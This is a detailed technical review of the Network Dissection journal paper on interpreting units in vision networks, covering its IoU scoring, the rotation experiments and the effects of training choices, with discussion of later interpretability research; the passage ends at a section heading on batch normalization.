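# "Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection": the journal paper by Zhou, Bau, Oliva and Torralba

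## What does the paper measure, and what did it add to the 2017 version?

Network Dissection is a method for finding out what the individual parts of an image-recognition network respond to. It matches each part to the closest concept in a fixed list of visual concepts, such as "lamp", "grass" or "red", and scores the fit. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Network Dissection* at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. Four of the five authors, all at MIT, then wrote a longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), which applies the same measurement to more networks under more conditions. They posted it in November 2017 and revised it in June 2018. It appeared in print in IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence in September 2019 (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2019).

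The networks are convolutional, meaning they pass an image through a stack of layers, each of which slides a set of small filters over the previous layer's output. At every position, a filter produces one number, which is high where the filter's pattern is present. The grid of these numbers is the filter's activation map. Here, a unit means one filter together with its activation map. AlexNet, the 2012 network used in most of the experiments, has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, and the last has 256 units.

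Most of the networks learned one of two tasks. Those trained on ImageNet classify the main object in a photograph into one of 1,000 classes, while those trained on Places classify the type of scene into one of 205 or 365 classes, depending on the version. The Places training labels name only the scene, such as "bedroom", and don't mark objects like lamps or beds. A unit that responds to lamps and little else is therefore slightly surprising, and it suggests the network may have learned a disentangled representation, meaning one whose separate variables each match a meaningful factor. Zhou and colleagues wanted to quantify how disentangled a layer's representation is.

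### How a unit gets its label

The concepts come from Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled"), a dataset the authors assembled from five existing image collections. It has 1,197 concepts in six categories.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

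The category counts add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. Human annotators outlined most of the objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel. Scene and texture labels cover whole images, and a program assigned one of eleven colour names to every pixel. One pixel can carry several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

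Zhou and colleagues run every Broden image through the trained network, without training it further. This gives an activation map $A_k(x)$ for each unit $k$ and image $x$. They then set a separate threshold $T_k$ for each unit, which its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all images, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$. Every unit is therefore "on" for the same share of positions.

The activation map is much coarser than the image. The authors enlarge it by bilinear interpolation to the size of the label masks and keep the region $M_k(x)$ where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. Then they compare this region with $L_c(x)$, the region that carries the label of concept $c$:

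$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

This is intersection over union, the area where the two regions overlap divided by the area that either covers. Both sums run over the dataset before the division, so to score high the unit has to be active on the right pixels and inactive elsewhere. The sums include only images with at least one label of the same category as $c$, because a picture from the texture collection, for example, has no object outlines to compare with.

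A unit counts as a detector if its IoU with some concept is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit is labeled with the one that scores highest. For a whole layer, the authors count the different concepts that have at least one detector and call this the number of unique detectors, so ten units that all detect dogs add only one. The paper uses this count to compare the "interpretability" of networks. Changing the 0.04 threshold changes how many detectors each network has, but the authors report that the order of the networks remains stable.

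Even units selected as examples score far below the maximum of 1, so a cutoff of 0.04 is not as low as it looks. On the project's web page, Bau, Zhou and colleagues display thirty selected units from three networks, with scores from 0.058 to 0.293.

### What the score can reach

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose, hypothetically, that a unit is active on 0.5% of the counted pixels and a concept covers 5% of them. At best, the unit's whole region lies inside the concept, so the overlap is 0.5%, the union is 5%, and the IoU is 0.10. Such a unit can never pass the cut for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, since 0.5 divided by 12.5 is 0.04.

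The cut is also stricter for large concepts than for small ones. If the concept covers 0.5% of the pixels, the same as the unit, about 8% of the unit's active area has to fall on it to reach 0.04. If the concept covers 5%, the figure is about 42%. (Real ceilings will differ somewhat. The 0.5% holds over all of Broden, and a unit can be active more or less often on the images that count for a given category.)

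This ceiling helps explain what Zhou and colleagues found when they varied the share of positions that count as active from 0.25% to 4%. They found fewer objects at the tightest settings, while at loose settings units shifted to general labels for colours, textures and large regions. One unit that had matched paintings and another that had matched horses both became "brown". They read this as a real but uninformative sensitivity, since both units do respond somewhat to brown, and chose 0.5% to bring out the finer selectivity. That seems right, but the ceiling must also contribute. Every pixel is assigned one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of the dataset and the common ones cover more. For a concept that covers 12.5%, going from 0.5% to 4% raises the best possible IoU from 0.04 to 0.32. Broad concepts that could hardly compete before can now win, so a unit's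 label depends partly on how much area the experimenter lets it cover.

### Do people agree with the labels?

Zhou and colleagues had paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk check the method's labels for units in an AlexNet trained on Places. They started with descriptions that people had written for each unit in an earlier study, and kept the units whose descriptions other raters confirmed. Raters then saw fifteen images with the unit's most active patches highlighted, next to a word or short phrase, and voted on whether the phrase described most of the patches. The raters did not know whether a person or the method had supplied the phrase.

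| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with a confirmed human description | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Human-written labels accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The method scores within 20 percentage points of people at conv5, but at conv1 it fails more than half the time. Bau and colleagues attribute the weak result at conv1 to Broden's vocabulary, because its colours and textures suit only a minority of the units there. The method also does poorly on texture units at conv5, where raters accepted 39% of its labels and 96% of the human ones, so these units are easy enough to describe. All the percentages exclude units that people could not describe, which make up about a quarter of conv5.

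The design also has a deeper weakness, which no one described formally until *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025). That paper shows that rating only the most activating images amounts to measuring recall, which is the share of cases where the unit is strongly active that contain the concept. If a unit responds to cats and dogs, the label "animal" gets the same perfect score as the correct label "pet", because raters never see the bears and flamingos that don't activate the unit. The 71% is therefore evidence that the labels fit the top images, but it can't rule out that many labels are too broad. Later labelling methods were evaluated in the same way. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) replaces hand-drawn masks with a model trained on images and captions, but its raters still judged the ten most activating images per unit.

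Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) described a better check in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. Raters would judge the label across all inputs, including weakly activating ones, and the score would be the correlation between the concept's presence and the unit's activation. Their comparison of several methods would have cost $108,000 if done naively, but they reduced the cost to $720 by choosing the most informative images and pooling noisy votes.

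The IoU score itself holds up better than the human check. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng put 18 scoring rules through two sanity tests, one that deleted a random half of a concept's labels and one that added random labels until the concept had twice as many. A sound score should drop in both tests. Only five rules passed, including IoU, which dropped for 94% of real units in the deletion test and for nearly all of them in the other. Recall never dropped when labels were added. On units whose correct concept is known in advance, however, IoU tied for fourth with the closely related F1 score, behind correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. They think this is probably because IoU needs a yes-or-no version of the activation, which throws information away, and because no single threshold suits every unit, which is also the problem with Network Dissection's 0.5% cutoff.

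### The biases that the authors admit

Zhou and colleagues list five limitations of the method. A unit may respond to something Broden has no label for, such as the corner of a room. It may respond to something narrower than any Broden label, such as the leg of a wooden stool, and then score badly on "chair". A group of units may represent a concept jointly, which testing one unit at a time cannot detect. The enlarged activation map may be misaligned by a few pixels. Counting unique detectors may favour large networks.

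Later work has made the most progress on the vocabulary. In 2020, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas proposed compositional labels, which are logical formulas like "(cat AND white) OR dog" that can be both narrower and more varied than one word. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, removed the fixed list of concepts. The user names any concepts, and a segmentation model draws the masks. On a scene network, the resulting IoU scores were close to those from human-drawn masks. The advantage appeared on a network that classifies bird species, for which La Rosa and Gilpin had no human-drawn masks of relevant concepts. Masks borrowed from a scene dataset produced labels such as "pool table". In a study with 100 participants, the labels from borrowed masks scored 1.51 out of 5 for relevance, and the open-vocabulary labels scored 4.30. The segmentation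 model still made errors, often mistaking vertical tanks for arcade machines.

Network Dissection can try every single concept, but there are too many formulas to try them all, so most programs extend only the few most promising candidates at each step. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) computed the true optimum for the first time and found that 10–40% of the earlier answers fell short of it when concepts overlap.

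*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses no masks. A language model proposes a label, an image generator makes pictures of it, and the unit's average response to them is used to judge whether the label is an improvement. On average, 25% of the concepts found this way were missing from predefined vocabularies. This supports Zhou and colleagues' worry about Broden, but the two benchmark scores in *LINE*'s main comparison failed the deletion test above, so they penalize overly narrow labels too little. Network Dissection is still a standard point of comparison, as in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026).

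The labels also depend on which Broden images are used. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, labelled the same 123 units of a scene network twice, using two parts of Broden. For 60 units the labels were very different. One unit, for example, was labelled "pool table" on the first part and "horse" on the second. They suspect this is because the two parts contain different mixes of images. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of one part and 0.5% of the other. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, redrew the labelled dataset 100 times from the same pool of images and found that Network Dissection's labels were more stable than CLIP-Dissect's. That experiment tested sampling noise, and labels that withstand it can still change when the kind of image changes.

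The paper's ranking illustrates the worry about large networks. ResNet has the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, but VGG comes first when the count is divided by the number of units in the layer. Zhou and colleagues prefer the plain count because it reflects how many different concepts a network covers. That is a reasonable choice, but the count doesn't measure how interpretable a typical unit is.

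### What the journal version added

Both papers use the same formula, dataset, 0.5% threshold and 0.04 cutoff. The journal paper adds new measurements and more explanation.

| Subject | 2017 conference paper | New in the journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Architectures | AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG, ResNet | DenseNet |
| Training tasks | Objects, scenes, ten self-supervised tasks | Image captioning, two more self-supervised tasks |
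| Rotation | One layer of one network | Ten repeats on each of two training sets; retraining after rotation |
| Training over time | Whole-layer counts up to 2.4 million steps | Counts up to 3 million steps; histories of single units; fine-tuning between ImageNet and Places |
| Width | conv5 tripled | conv2 to conv5 all tripled |
| Use of the units | Detector counts against accuracy on one dataset | Three other datasets; explanations of single predictions |
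| Human check | By layer | Also by category of concept |
| Discussion | A remark on Broden's vocabulary | The threshold and the five biases |

Self-supervised tasks are those whose answers are already in the data, such as restoring the colours of a grey photograph. Rotation replaces each unit with a mixture of all the units in its layer, without losing information. The captioning network, which was trained to write sentences about photographs, had many object detectors in its last convolutional layer.

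The 2017 conference paper already included two results that readers often associate with the journal article: the effects of dropout (switching off randomly chosen units during training) and of batch normalization (rescaling each unit's activations during training). The journal version repeats them with the same accuracy figures. The repeated rotations and the retraining matter more for the paper's main claim, because the 2017 evidence for single units as special directions came from one layer of one network.

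## Would any other set of directions be as easy to interpret?

At each position in an image, the 256 units of AlexNet's conv5 produce 256 numbers, which define a point in a 256-dimensional space with one axis per unit. These axes form the layer's natural basis. Every other direction in the space corresponds to a weighted sum of units, which has its own activation map and can be labelled the same way as a single unit. If these sums matched visual concepts as well as the units do, there would be little reason to care that a particular unit detects lamps.

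In 2017 there was evidence that random directions were as easy to interpret as individual units. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took a layer's output $\phi(x)$ and searched held-out images for those that maximised the activation of one unit, then for those that maximised $\langle \phi(x), v \rangle$ for a random direction $v$. In both AlexNet and a network that reads handwritten digits, the top images for a random direction resembled each other about as much as the top images for a unit. They concluded that the natural basis, in which each direction is one unit, is no better than a random one for inspecting a layer, and that the space as a whole contains the meaning. However, they judged the resemblance by eye, from a short row of images per direction.

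Zhou and colleagues considered two hypotheses. The first is that interpretable directions are common, so almost any direction reveals some concept, and units do so only because they are directions too. The second is that such directions are unusual, and that training converges to a special basis in which single units line up with meaningful factors. If the first is right, replacing the units with random mixtures of units should leave the number of unique detectors about the same, even if the concepts change. If the second is right, the number should fall.

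### The rotation test

Zhou and colleagues made the mixtures by applying a random 256-by-256 orthogonal matrix $Q$ to conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places205. An orthogonal matrix rotates the space without changing the distances between points. They drew $Q$ so that every rotation was equally likely. The squares of the 256 weights in each mixture add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16.

To see why this loses no information, write $f(x)$ for the output of conv5 and $g$ for the rest of the network, so that the network computes $g(f(x))$. The rotated layer produces $r = Qf(x)$. Now define a new upper part, $g'(r) = g(Q^T r)$. Since $Q^T Q$ is the identity matrix,

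$$g'(Qf(x)) = g(Q^T Q f(x)) = g(f(x))$$

The new network therefore gives the same answer as the old one for every image. Its rotated layer, however, had 80% fewer unique detectors.

Zhou and colleagues also rotated the layer gradually. Any rotation splits into turns within separate planes, and the fractional power $Q^\alpha$ reduces each turn to a fraction $\alpha$ of its full angle. The number of unique detectors fell as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1. The journal version's ten repeats used the full rotation, on an AlexNet trained on Places365 and on one trained on ImageNet. The number fell for both networks. It fell more for the Places365 network, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to that network having more detectors to begin with. The drop was therefore not due to one particular rotation or training set, although every network in the test was an AlexNet.

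A comparison of the best detectors for five concepts, before and after rotation, suggests why Szegedy and colleagues saw something so different. For most of the concepts, the rotated detector had a lower IoU and less consistent top patches. But for heads, the rotated detector's top patches looked highly consistent, and only the IoU showed that it matched heads less well over the whole dataset.

The two checks cover very different amounts of data. Broden has roughly 60,000 images and conv5 has 169 positions per image, so a unit that is "on" at 0.5% of positions is on at about 50,000 of them. Someone looking at the top patches sees perhaps fifteen of these. A random mixture weights some units more heavily than others, and its strongest responses probably occur where one of those units is exceptionally active. The top patches then look like that unit's patches, while the rest of the 50,000 positions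 show a jumble of different things. Szegedy and colleagues may well have described their images correctly, but those images couldn't support the conclusion about directions in general.

### Can a network work with rotated features?

The algebra above relies on someone inserting $Q^T$ by hand. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network can learn to use rotated features by itself. They took an AlexNet that classified Places365 scenes with 50.3% accuracy and froze it up to pool5, the pooling step that shrinks conv5's activation maps. Then they reinitialised and retrained the three fully connected layers above it. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original features and 51.7% with the rotated ones. They concluded that interpretability must be measured separately from accuracy, because two networks can be equally accurate and differ greatly in how many concepts their units detect.

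That conclusion is right, but the retraining adds little to what the algebra already shows. The first retrained layer, fc6, first multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. If it receives $Qp$ instead of $p$, the weights $WQ^T$ give exactly the same result as $W$ did on $p$. Random starting weights usually favour no direction, and ordinary gradient descent doesn't introduce a preference, so the rotated features should also be about as easy to learn from, and the rotated network shouldn't do much worse.

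Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, ran what looks like the same experiment and got the opposite result. They took a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 92% accuracy. They rotated a layer, froze it and retrained all the later layers, then repeated this for each later layer in turn. Accuracy fell sharply despite the retraining, and the error was about as high as if the frozen layers had never been trained. Rotating just one layer also clearly reduced accuracy, especially when the layer was deeper in the network.

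The difference lies in where the rotation happens. Brown and colleagues rotated the pre-activations, which are a layer's numbers before the activation function. In most of these networks that function is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If two units have pre-activations (2, 1) for one image and (2, 3) for another, ReLU changes neither pair, so later layers can tell the images apart. If the pairs are first rotated by a quarter turn, they become (−1, 2) and (−3, 2), and ReLU turns both into (0, 2). Retraining later layers cannot separate them again. Zhou and colleagues rotated pool5, which comes after conv5's ReLU and just before a matrix multiplication that can absorb the rotation.

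The two results are consistent. The choice of axes greatly affects what a layer computes, because the activation function acts along those axes, but it makes little difference to a linear layer applied to the output.

### Better than random is not the same as best

The 80% fall rules out the idea that all directions are equally easy to interpret. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the second hypothesis, that training lines up meaningful factors with single units, because in 256 dimensions units could easily be more interpretable than random directions without lining up with those factors.

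Random directions are a weak comparison. Suppose a network represents "lamp" along a direction 60 degrees from the nearest unit. That is a poor match, with a cosine of 0.5 (1 would be perfect and 0 no match at all). After a random rotation, the closest of the 256 new units will typically have a cosine of only about 0.18. The original unit is a much closer match, even though a direction pointing straight at "lamp" would be much better than either. IoU doesn't translate directly into cosines, but the same problem applies. To find out how good the units are, one needs to compare them with the best available directions as well as random ones.

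de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, made both comparisons for 12 language models. They rotated each model's activations with the same $Q^\alpha$ procedure and also trained a rotation to match the target as well as possible. As targets they used the activations of other models, brain scans of people reading sentences, and linguistic features such as grammaticality or the emotional tone of a word. For each target variable they picked the single best-correlated axis on one set of sentences or words and scored it on another.

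The original axes did consistently better than random ones, but by small margins. The average correlation between models was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. For the brain scans it was 0.065 against 0.054 in one experiment and 0.071 against 0.052 in the other. The trained rotation did better than the original axes in all 12 models on every target, mostly by a wide margin. One rotation fitted to all the linguistic features did about as well as separate ones, so its advantage doesn't come from fitting a separate rotation to each feature.

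This shows that a network's axes can be better than random ones without being the right ones, though it doesn't show that this is the case for conv5. De Varda and colleagues note that the axes of vision networks come much closer to the optimum than those of language models. Zhou and colleagues never looked for the best rotation of conv5, and later work on learned directions found how much room for improvement there was.

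### Why are units special at all?

The rotation test shows that units are unusually easy to interpret, but not why. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer a general explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They start with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, where no axis is special. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights by its inverse, changes all the axes but leaves the model's output unchanged. An activation function applied to each unit separately breaks this symmetry. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes features more likely to line up with the units.

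Having a reason to align with the axes doesn't guarantee that features will. In their account, the pressure to store more features than the network has units works against alignment, because some features must then lie between the axes. They treat a privileged basis as the minimum condition for asking whether a unit is interpretable, and conv5 meets that condition because a ReLU follows its filters.

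One can test whether activation functions cause the alignment by changing their special directions and seeing whether the representation changes to match. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, did this with small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR photographs. Bird designed activation functions whose special directions mostly do not coincide with the units. In one network, a layer of 24 units had 48 special directions. The method sweeps a cone through the activation space and measures the share of activations inside it at each angle. After training, the activations clustered around the activation function's special directions, or pointed directly away from them, and did not cluster around the unit axes.

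*Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025) compares two versions of one activation function. The ordinary version applies tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, to each unit. The other applies it to the length of the whole activation vector and leaves the direction unchanged, so it favours no axis. The two agree along the unit axes and differ only in between. Activations tended to form separate clusters arranged around the axes with the ordinary version and stayed more continuous with the other. The networks were tiny, and Bird deliberately removed other possible influences, so the results identify one cause but don't show how much it contributes in a network like AlexNet.

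The activation function explains why features might line up with units, but not which features will. The task could help determine that. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found consistent axes across networks with different architectures and training objectives, across individual brains, and between brains and networks. Axes can recur more often than randomly rotated axes would and still fall far short of a one-to-one match, so this result doesn't contradict another finding by Brown and colleagues. They matched the units of separately trained networks and found that the match barely improved as they made the networks wider. For all but the narrowest networks, the match was worse than between two untrained networks.

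There is some evidence that shared axes help networks classify images. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10, pushing each either towards or away from the axes of a reference network. Those pushed towards the reference were more accurate at every layer tested, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. However, the measure of alignment depends on the overall arrangement of the activations as well as on single units, so the networks pushed away may have lost accuracy because they gave up a good arrangement, whatever their axes. Training a third group towards a rotated copy of the reference would help to separate the effect of the axes from that of the arrangement.

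Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that under certain conditions the task forces the axes to match. Their argument uses the kink in ReLU. A unit's output changes slope where its input crosses zero, and if later layers use that unit, the kink carries over into what they compute. An invertible linear map can't remove a kink. So if a linear map translates one network's activations into another's, both before and after the activation function, the kinks of one must land on the kinks of the other, and this pins down the units. The theorem gives a lower bound on the share of units that match:

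$$\text{AxisAlign}_\ell \geq \frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell}$$

Here $d_\ell$ is the number of units in layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of units in that layer whose kinks (or curves, for smoother functions) a network needs to reduce its error to $\varepsilon$. In a layer of 256 units, at least 78% would have to match if the task needed 200 of them, but the guarantee would fall to 8% if it needed only 20. The guarantee is therefore weaker for wide networks with many more units than the task needs, which may partly explain why Brown and colleagues saw so little convergence.

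The theorem depends on the activation function acting on each unit, so the task and the activation function are complementary explanations here more than rival ones. Even together, they don't explain everything. de Varda and colleagues measured the residual stream, a running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. No activation function acts on its separate axes, yet they were still better than random. The advantage was close to zero before training (0.003) and grew to about 0.014 by the end. The researchers suspect this is due to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update of every weight separately and so treats the existing axes differently from others.

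None of this explains why the axes should match words that people use, since two networks can share an axis that means nothing to a human observer. Zhou and colleagues' result also depends on a fact about scene recognition: lamps and beds are useful for telling rooms apart, and people have words for them.

### Are more accurate networks more interpretable?

The rotated AlexNet shows that a network can lose most of its detectors and keep its accuracy. In networks that people actually train, the number of detectors might still be linked to accuracy. To check, Zhou and colleagues took many networks, trained a linear classifier on the output of each one's last convolutional layer, and measured accuracy on three other datasets, two of scenes and one of objects. Networks with more unique object detectors tended to do better.

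They point out an exception on object images, where the best features came from a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, which has fewer unique object detectors than the same architecture trained on Places365. They suggest that accuracy on a new dataset depends on how well the detectors suit that dataset as well as on how many there are. The overall correlation also has a weakness, because the networks form two clear clusters, with supervised networks high in both accuracy and interpretability and self-supervised ones low in both. Nearly all the self-supervised networks were also AlexNets or close relatives, while the supervised group included much deeper networks. A difference between two groups can produce a correlation even if accuracy and interpretability have no direct connection.

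Among newer networks, the more capable ones are not necessarily easier to interpret. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared six vision transformers, two of them supervised and four of them foundation models, which learn general-purpose features from large collections of images, in some cases with captions. The study tested new directions extracted from each network with sparse autoencoders, rather than individual units. Participants saw examples of what activates a direction, then either clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new image or described it in words. The analysis covers 377 participants.

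The larger supervised network scored 86 out of 100 on the clicking task, where 50 is chance. The four foundation models, all of about the same size, scored between 71 and 80, and their features were also harder to describe. Yet the foundation models were more accurate on ImageNet. In 2017, networks trained without class labels were both less accurate and harder to interpret than supervised networks. By 2026 they had become more accurate than supervised networks but were still harder to interpret, which suggests that the type of training caused much of the earlier correlation between accuracy and interpretability.

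Colin and colleagues go further and say that interpretability and task performance are largely unrelated, but six networks are too few to show that. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy and with segmentation were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. Even −0.77 is not statistically significant with six networks, so the study could easily have missed a real trade-off. How tightly a feature's activation concentrates on one part of the image did predict interpretability, with a correlation of 0.91 on the clicking task. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages such local features, scored well above its predecessor DINOv2 on that task (79.6 against 71).

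## How do training time, dropout, batch normalization and width change what units detect?

Comparing finished networks rarely shows which difference matters, because they differ in so many ways. Zhou and colleagues therefore took an AlexNet trained on Places205 and changed one training condition at a time. All the variants were about equally accurate.

| Variant | Accuracy | conv5 detectors compared with the baseline |
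|---|---|---|
| Baseline, and three repeats from new random weights | about 50.0% | similar numbers, both in total and unique |
| No dropout | 49.2% | more for textures, fewer for objects |
| Batch normalization in every convolutional layer | 50.5% | markedly fewer unique detectors |

Only the repeated training runs show how much the counts vary by chance, because there was just one network without dropout and one with batch normalization. Similar counts don't mean that the repeated runs learned the same concepts or that their units match one to one.

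### When do detectors appear?

The baseline trained for 300,000 iterations of 256 images each, and Zhou and colleagues followed the run to 3,000,000 iterations. Object and part detectors began to appear in conv5 at about 10,000 iterations. By then the network had processed 2.56 million images, slightly more than one pass through the 2.4 million in Places205.

Some units settled even earlier. Unit 138 detected snowy mountains by iteration 2,446, about a quarter of the way through the first pass. Others changed concepts during training. Units 74 and 108 both detected roads before they detected cars and airplanes, respectively. Cars stand on roads and airplanes on runways, so these units may have learned to detect the surroundings before the object.

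Other work also points to the first pass as a special period. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked class selectivity, which measures how strongly a unit favours one class:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average activation on all other classes. A score of 1 means the unit is active for only one class. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data. Over the next few passes, it fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last block.

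Ranadive and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity in the early and middle layers. Accuracy fell if the penalty applied from the start, but hardly changed if it began after the first pass through the training data. They suspect that the network is nearly linear at first, so later layers can use crude class signals from earlier ones as a shortcut. This is consistent with the detectors that appear in conv5 early in training, but doesn't explain them, because a unit can be selective for a class without detecting a concept.

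Much longer training seems to matter less. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) measured the "clarity" of units, meaning how similar a unit's fifty most activating images are according to a separate vision model. They trained several networks on a few dozen ImageNet classes and saw no large changes between 100 and 400 passes through the training data. In a VGG-13, clarity was 42.2% after about 40 passes and 42.1% after about 240. Like the human check of Network Dissection's labels, this measure covers only the top images, so a unit's weaker responses could still have changed.

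### Do units pass through other kinds of concept first?

Zhou and colleagues found no evidence that a unit starts by detecting something simple, such as a texture, and builds up to an object. They report that units in conv5 do not become texture or material detectors before they become object or part detectors.

The paper's evidence is detector counts for the whole layer and the histories of six units. The counts make a general texture phase unlikely, but some units could still have gone through one, because the totals stay the same if as many units enter a category as leave it. An early colour phase would also be hard to see, because the 0.04 threshold is especially strict for concepts that cover as much area as colours do.

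Fine-tuning, which means training a finished network further on a new task, can change what a unit detects. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on Places365, unit 15 changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. In between, its best Broden label was the colour "white" and then the texture "crystalline".

That doesn't refute the claim about training from scratch. Unit 15 already responded to white, furry things, and waterfalls are white too. While the unit no longer matched dogs well and didn't yet match waterfalls, white could easily have been its best label. A randomly initialised unit has no earlier concept to lose. The method also reports only the highest-scoring label, so a small change in the scores can look like a jump between categories.

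Still, the properties that units detect generally shift from simple to complex during training. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) compares an untrained network with a trained one. Low-level properties such as colour predict the untrained units' responses well, while class labels are better predictors for the trained units. The comparison covers only the two endpoints, so we can't tell from it whether any unit passes through an intermediate stage, but it does show that "no transitions" is too strong as a general description of learning.

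### What survives a change of task?

About half of the units kept their concept during fine-tuning (139 of 256 from ImageNet to Places, and 135 of 256 in the other direction). The fine-tuned networks reached almost the same accuracy as networks trained from scratch and did so faster, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the reuse of features.

What the units detected changed to reflect the new dataset. When a network trained on ImageNet was trained further on Places, units 136 and 144 switched from detecting dogs to detecting horses and cows, which appear in Places classes such as "pasture" and "corral". The number of unique object detectors first fell and then rose. When a network trained on Places was trained further on ImageNet, several units became dog detectors, as one would expect from ImageNet's many dog breeds, and the number of unique object detectors slowly declined.

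Zhou and colleagues sorted the 117 units that changed on the way to Places by what their old and new concepts had in common.

| What stayed similar | Units | Share of the 117 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 47 | 40% |
| Texture | 31 | 26% |
| Colour | 18 | 15% |
| Type of object | 13 | 11% |
| No clear pattern | 8 | 7% |

So most units that changed seem to have reused a visual pattern they already detected to detect a new concept. This is plausible because fine-tuning starts from the old weights. But the paper gives no rule for judging similarity and no comparison with randomly paired concepts. Many unrelated pairs would probably share a shape, texture or colour too, so the 7% without a clear pattern is hard to interpret.

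### Why does the place of dropout matter?

The baseline AlexNet uses dropout only in fc6 and fc7, two fully connected layers above conv5. Without it, conv5 had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, so dropout seemed to help object detectors form.

A follow-up experiment had the opposite result. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, kept the dropout in fc6 and fc7 and added it to conv5, switching off a random half of its units in each training batch. Accuracy fell by 2%, and the number of interpretable units in conv5 fell sharply.

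The two results fit together because dropout on conv5 favors spreading a concept over several units. If a single conv5 unit carries "bed", the network can't detect beds in half of its training batches. If five units each carry the information, all five are off only about 3% of the time. Clean copies would lower the number of unique detectors but not the total, so the drop in interpretable units suggests that many units came to carry only part of a concept, or parts of several.

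Dropout in fc6 and fc7 leaves every conv5 unit on, so it creates no such need for copies in conv5. It does make combinations of units in the upper layers unreliable, which may favour conv5 units that are informative by themselves. For example, a bed is strong evidence of a bedroom, while a striped texture helps only in combination with other evidence. Zhou and colleagues do not explain this result.

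Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) similarly argue, in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, that a network makes only as many copies as it needs to withstand the dropout rate used in training. To test this, they trained small networks on handwritten digits, some with correct labels and some with random ones, at dropout rates of 10% to 30%. Switching off a share of units no larger than the training dropout rate did little harm to any of the networks. When more units were switched off, the networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much faster than the others.

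*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to 50% in small networks trained to determine whether groups of four bits contained an odd number of ones. The reduction was sharp in narrow networks and milder in wide ones, which supports the idea that redundant copies of features leave less room for others.

The number of units relative to classes may also explain a result that seems inconsistent with the conv5 experiment. Dreyer and colleagues found that 40% dropout made the units of a VGG-13 more redundant, as expected, but also raised their clarity from 41.8% to 47.1%. One unit responded to both feathers and sunsets, but its counterpart in the network with dropout responded only to flamingo feathers. That network had over 500 units in the layer for a few dozen classes, so it had room for redundant units that each responded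 to a single concept. AlexNet's conv5 has only 256 units for 365 types of scene. However, the two studies used different measures, and dropout made little difference in Dreyer and colleagues' ResNets, so testing this explanation would require varying width and dropout together.

### Does batch normalization rotate the axes?

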